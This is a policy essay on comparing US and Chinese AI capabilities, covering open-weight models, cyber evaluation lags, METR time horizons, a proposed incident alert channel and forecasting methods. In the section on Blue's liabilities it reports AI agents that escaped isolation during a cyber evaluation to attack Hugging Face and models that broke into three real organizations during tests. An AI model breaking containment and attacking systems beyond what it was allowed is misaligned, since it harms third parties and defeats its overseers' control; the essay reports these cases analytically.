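When a rival releases its AI models openly, the United States benefits as well as the rival. American assessors can examine the models on their own servers, and American companies can use them cheaply. CNAS found that Chinese models on one popular marketplace sold for as little as one-seventeenth the price of comparable American models.

The House committee sees a danger in this. In its report, the chairmen recall that Congress's intelligence committee warned about the Chinese equipment makers Huawei and ZTE in 2012, but that small rural carriers kept buying their equipment because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to pay to remove it. The House committee found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track.

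The comparison with Huawei is only partly convincing. A company that has downloaded a model can run it on its own computers indefinitely, and the UK institute counts this among the benefits of open weights, since the developer cannot change or withdraw the model. The greater danger is how the model might behave. The committee warned that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests do not detect. That warning is reasonable but difficult to disprove, because an official could repeat it about any model that had passed every test. Without evidence from actual models, it remains a worst-case estimate.

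### Attack and defense

In cyber operations, the lag is also the time defenders have to prepare. When a closed American model becomes able to find a new kind of flaw, companies with access to it can start repairs before an open model without safeguards can find the same flaws. If repairs take 6 months and the open model arrives after 4, attackers have 2 months to exploit the flaws that remain. Cutting a month from repairs helps defenders as much as adding a month to the lag. Defenders have this head start only while attackers can't use the closed model.

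The UK institute observed unusually large jumps in cyber ability in two American models in April 2026, and warned that its four-to-seven-month figure did not predict how soon open models would match them. Kimi K3 had not matched them by July. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent.

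A lower price can partly make up for lower ability. By the institute's estimates, $850 would pay for 10 long runs with Claude Opus 4.5, about 18 with GLM-5.2 or about 700 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. But 700 runs help little if the model gets stuck at the same step every time. The simulation also had no defenders watching the network, and on a real network the first few failures might raise an alarm. A threat assessment based on such tests therefore describes an unopposed attacker. Nobody has published a comparable test with Blue's best models defending the network.

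### Blue's own liabilities

A net assessment must also include Blue's weaknesses, and some of the clearest in 2026 were at American laboratories. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cyber evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests.

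These incidents show that American models can carry out serious attacks, which would count as a strength in a list of capabilities, but they also reveal a weakness, because the developers could not always keep the models within limits. A laboratory that has to stop its work after such an accident loses part of its lead, and an armed force that knows about the accident may take longer to field the next model.

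According to The Decoder, Hugging Face used open-weight models to fend off the attack. Chinese companies make the most capable open-weight models, so an American company may rely on Chinese models to defend against American ones. An index would count this as a Chinese export and an American dependence, but the company under attack might be glad to have the models.

Red presumably has liabilities of its own. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the official tests, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards. But the American incidents are public largely because the companies and outside investigators reported them. An assessor who counted only published accidents would make the more open side look more careless, and could not tell a Chinese laboratory with good controls from one that keeps its accidents secret.

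## What AI changes, and who could do the comparing

Unreported accidents are only one gap in the evidence about AI. Marshall's assessors studied forces that took years to build, and they could at least ask the American services what they had. Someone comparing AI programs has much less time, and may find that nobody knows exactly what their own side's best models can do.

### Trends that change within months

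Soviet forces changed slowly by comparison. In 1977 the Congressional Budget Office expected even the Soviet fleet of nuclear-powered submarines to grow by only about 9 percent a year. So an assessment that took a year to write was still usable when it reached the secretary of defense.

The closest measure for AI is METR's "time horizon." This is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. Several later estimates put the doubling time at about four months, which would mean eightfold growth in a year.

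The doubling time also affects what a capability lag means. If the horizon doubles every d months and Red is L months behind, Blue's models can handle tasks longer by a factor of

2^(L ÷ d).

| Capability lag | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 8 months | 2.2 | 4 | 6.3 |
| 18 months | 5.9 | 23 | 64 |

The three-month column is close to the 89 days that METR calculated in January 2026 for the period since 2024. The bottom row uses President Trump's claim, quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* in September 2026, that the United States led China "by at least a year, maybe a year and a half." The low end of his claim matches the top of CNAS's range of published estimates, which was 3 to 12 months.

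An official who knew the lag was exactly eight months still could not tell whether Red's models handled tasks about half as long as Blue's or only a sixth as long. The table also assumes both sides improve at the same pace. Most of METR's tasks involve software, so a fourfold difference in task length does not amount to the same difference in military strength.

Uncertainty about the doubling time matters most in long forecasts. Marshall trusted forecasts of military forces only about four years ahead. Over that period, a horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 116-fold, while one that doubles every four months grows 4,096-fold. A three-month difference in the doubling time therefore changes the result by a factor of 35.

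Other parts of the comparison still change slowly. Power plants and chip factories take years to build, and armies don't change their purchasing rules or habits much faster. An assessor could cover these in a long study revised once a year and attach a short table of model test results updated every month or two. The long study might matter more, since slow fielding can outweigh a lead in models.

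### Measuring one's own side

Cold War analysts often struggled to get figures on American forces, but somebody usually had them. The general who corrected the CIA's count of tanks in an American division had commanded that division. No AI laboratory has comparable figures for what its best model can do. METR says its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the best American models have reached that level.

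A test with a ceiling can make the weaker side look closer than it is. Suppose Blue's best model can do 64-hour tasks and Red's can do 16-hour tasks. With a doubling time of four months, Red is eight months behind. If the test cannot distinguish between models above 16 hours, both sides get the same score, and an analyst who trusts the scores will report that Red has caught up. The analyst should report that Blue is at 16 hours or more and that the lag is unknown. Harder tests would help, but they take time to prepare because skilled people have to spend days on each task to establish how long it takes.

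Blue's future pace is even less certain. Anthropic says its model Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February, though people still supervised the work. If AI speeds up AI research, an assessor would need that figure to project the American lead. But Anthropic made the measurement itself and used its own models for the ratings. The figure may be right, but it deserves the caution that net assessors applied to a military service's reports on its own readiness. A company might want a high number to impress investors or a low one to discourage regulation.

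### Who has the job now

Barnett and Scher list two of these problems among their open research questions: how to measure the American lead, and how much of private AI development governments should be able to see. The Pentagon owned the American missiles it assessed during the Cold War, but private companies own the leading American AI models and hold most of the test results. An assessor therefore needs the companies' cooperation or a law that compels it.

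Four months after Hegseth ordered the office closed, the White House asked for something very close to a net assessment in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It told the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to regularly compare how far the national security agencies of the United States, its competitors and its adversaries had adopted AI, and it called the results "AI net assessments." Public comparisons mostly leave out adoption, which the U.S. agencies are best placed to study on both sides. No such assessment appears to be public, so outsiders cannot tell how well the agencies have done the work. The White House also asked the agencies to adjust their own AI programs in response, which gives an agency that wants more AI a reason to conclude that it is behind.

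In the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, Congress ordered the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI. The committee must forecast advanced AI systems, study how adversaries are pursuing them and report to Congress by the end of January 2027. It would have much of the material for a net assessment, but the senior Pentagon officials who lead it also help decide what the department buys.

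CAISI's mandate is civilian. In June 2025 the Commerce Department told it to assess the capabilities of American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international AI competition. CAISI can test both sides' models with the same method and has published its results, which the intelligence agencies rarely do. It does not command armed forces or buy weapons, and it is poorly placed to learn how quickly either military puts a model into service. It also depends on voluntary agreements for access to models that American companies have not released. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025 would make testing compulsory but put the Energy Department in charge of it.

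An independent institute could set its own questions and publish without clearance, though it would have less access to secret evidence. For example, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced compute by renting foreign data centers and another 7 percent from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The forecast is useful because a count of chips inside China would miss the rented ones. But the institute has argued against selling China advanced chips, so readers should check whether its assumptions favor that position.

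None of these bodies covers the whole comparison. It might be most practical for CAISI to measure the models and a small defense office to add how long militaries take to field them and what they use them for, with outsiders checking whatever both can release. A restored Office of Net Assessment could be that defense office if it could still criticize American programs without permission from the officials who run them.

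### What Washington and Beijing agreed

The two governments could also compare information directly. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20, 2026. The US left chip export controls out of the proposal. Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led the talks with Bessent. *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, a Chinese state television report by 央视新闻, describes them as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. Days later, Trump and Chinese leader Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to set up the alert channel and hold another round of talks in November.

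*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) mentions earlier official talks in Geneva and an agreement between Xi and President Joe Biden to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons decisions. The paper compares 44 American and Chinese government and company documents and finds at least moderate overlap on every major kind of risk except privacy. That suggests the two sides have something to discuss, but the documents date from April 2024 or earlier, and much of the American evidence came from a Biden order that Trump has since revoked. Even if both sides worry about unreliable AI, neither will necessarily reveal how reliable its own systems are.

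China wanted more from November than a telephone line. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from the Chinese state media account 玉渊谭天, said the two sides should first agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control. They should then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens if someone fails to report one. Without records of past incidents, it argued, nobody could learn how the risks were changing. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent's list included preventing misunderstandings and sharing ways to test advanced models.

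The presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major operation without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. ("SI," for "super intelligence," is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI.) NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the Chinese news agency Xinhua quoted Xi as saying that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control," which is compatible with Bessent's account but much vaguer.

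TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. An officer who approves a machine's recommendation after two seconds is in some sense involved in the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that China's military wants AI so it can act faster than its opponents, and that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He also thought there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or prolong a war. Net assessors write such scenarios, and the two governments could work through some together without showing each other their models.

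The next formal round was due on November 27, according to the Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網). No account of that meeting appears to be public.

### Why an incident message needs evidence

The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche on a problem the channel is supposed to solve. If American AI agents broke into sensitive Chinese systems, it is unclear how Washington could convince Beijing that this was not an attack.

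Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 30 percent chance that the break-in was deliberate. Washington then sends a message calling it an accident. It would always do so after a real accident, but it might also do so after 80 percent of deliberate attacks. The message lowers the chance of an attack only to

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7) ≈ 26 percent.

If the message had to include records that only one attacker in ten could fake, the chance would fall to about 4 percent. The evidence sent with the message matters more than the speed of the line.

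Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. He said they would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other and probably assign technical staff to the work. California already requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The deadline is normally 15 days, which would be too slow in a crisis.

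A channel of this kind would deal with accidents, not with who is stronger, so it would not produce a net assessment. But agreed definitions and incident records would give assessors on both sides better material, including on the other side's accidents, which they now mostly cannot see. Exchanging test methods could also help. If both governments tested the same open-weight model and got different scores, they would learn how much of their disagreement came from the tests, and neither would have to reveal a secret system.

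### What officials might do with the answer

People who want such comparisons expect them to calm officials who fear that the rival is about to win. Within a week of Kimi K3's release, for example, official tests contradicted the most excited claims about it. Kyle Chan told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in an American lead gave him "more leeway" to approve talks with China. If Chan is right, evidence of a lead can make cooperation easier. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said in VOA that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes any bargain harder. A credible estimate that China was further behind might therefore help, if Beijing believed it too.

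But the same confidence led Trump to refuse to slow down or share technology. "When you're leading, you don't open it up," he said, according to CBS News. After Shenzhen, Bessent said China was "probably many years behind" in chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that he also called the American lead the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. Both claims can be true, since one is about chips and the other about models, but together they let officials treat almost any finding as a reason to press on.

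Critics also worry that officials would use a comparison to find the rival's weak points, as they did for cost-imposing strategies in the Cold War. If nearly 40 percent of China's advanced compute would come from rented and smuggled chips, as the Institute for Progress forecasts, officials could put pressure on China by targeting those sources. The Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips on November 16. Nobody has shown that the forecast prompted the rules, and The Straits Times points to domestic politics, including a scandal at the chip company Nvidia. China said the rules violated understandings between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures, but on November 24 it extended its pause on some of its own export curbs.

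Barnett and Scher describe a more dangerous use for assessment in one scenario, where countries hold back AI development by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. They think this could be stable only if each side can see the other's projects clearly, and they still rate the risk of war as high. A government could use a good assessment to confirm that its rival had not secretly moved ahead, but also to choose what to attack.

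Defenders of comparison can reply that officials will act on some estimate anyway, and a poor one is unlikely to make them less aggressive. This is persuasive for the size of the lead, since Trump was already quoting figures of one to two years, but less so for the rival's weak points, because not knowing them may keep officials from making some reckless plans. Assessment rules can't stop a government from exploiting what it learns, but an assessor can include an estimate of how the rival would respond.

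Whoever commissions the work can also influence it. A laboratory seeking looser rules or an official seeking a larger budget would like to hear that China is close behind. An administration that wants credit for its policies would prefer to hear that the American lead is large. It would help to let the assessor choose some of the questions and to fund the work from more than one source.

### Publication and other safeguards

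Publishing an assessment lets other people find its mistakes and makes it harder for officials to quote only the parts that suit them. But it also shows the rival where America is weak, and the rival may be alarmed to read where America is ahead. Officials can still quote selectively, as administrations did for years when they cited public comparisons of American and Soviet forces to defend their budgets.

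The speed of AI progress makes this conflict easier to manage. The CIA's submarine calculation stayed secret for 39 years. An assessment of AI models would lose most of its military value much sooner, because at a four-month doubling time the best models' horizon grows 64-fold in two years. The government could therefore publish most model comparisons after a year or two and withhold the parts that stay sensitive longer, such as intelligence sources and weak points in data centers. It could publish the methods immediately.

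Reporting a range is the simplest protection against a worst-case estimate. If an assessor reports a lag of "3 to 12 months, most likely 7", it is harder to present 3 months as the finding. The assessor should also state the assumption that affects the range most, such as how long each side holds back finished models. Somebody will still quote only the lowest number, but others can then cite the full estimate.

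Recorded forecasts would show over time whether an assessor leaned toward alarm or complacency. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average of

(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose assessors make 20 forecasts that a Chinese model will reach a given American score by a given date, and it happens 8 times. Someone who said 90 percent every time scores 0.49, someone who said 10 percent scores 0.33, and someone who said 40 percent scores 0.24. The measure penalizes errors in both directions.

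Wohlstetter had to wait years to check the Pentagon's missile forecasts, while many AI forecasts could be checked within months. Twenty forecasts about the same two companies would still be weak evidence, as the overlapping forecasts he checked were. Forecasters should also state what policy they assume. If the November chip rules work, China will rent less compute than the Institute for Progress expected, but that would not mean the forecast was careless. The American forecast of Soviet missile defenses may have failed for a similar reason.

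A second team could challenge assumptions that ranges and scores do not test, if its organizers did not choose members from only one side of the debate, as Team B's did. For AI, one team could argue that China is about to catch up and the other that it is far behind, with positions assigned by lottery. Both teams would need the same evidence, including company data, and would have to compare China with the United States and record forecasts. Many of the experts would have ties to the AI laboratories, so each team should disclose them.

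Team B's members thought twelve weeks was too short, and time would be a problem here too. With a doubling time of four months, the best models' horizon grows by about 60 percent in twelve weeks. Two teams that took that long over the latest test scores would be arguing about models that newer ones had overtaken. They would do better to spend the time on compute and fielding, where the evidence stays current longer and outsiders know least.
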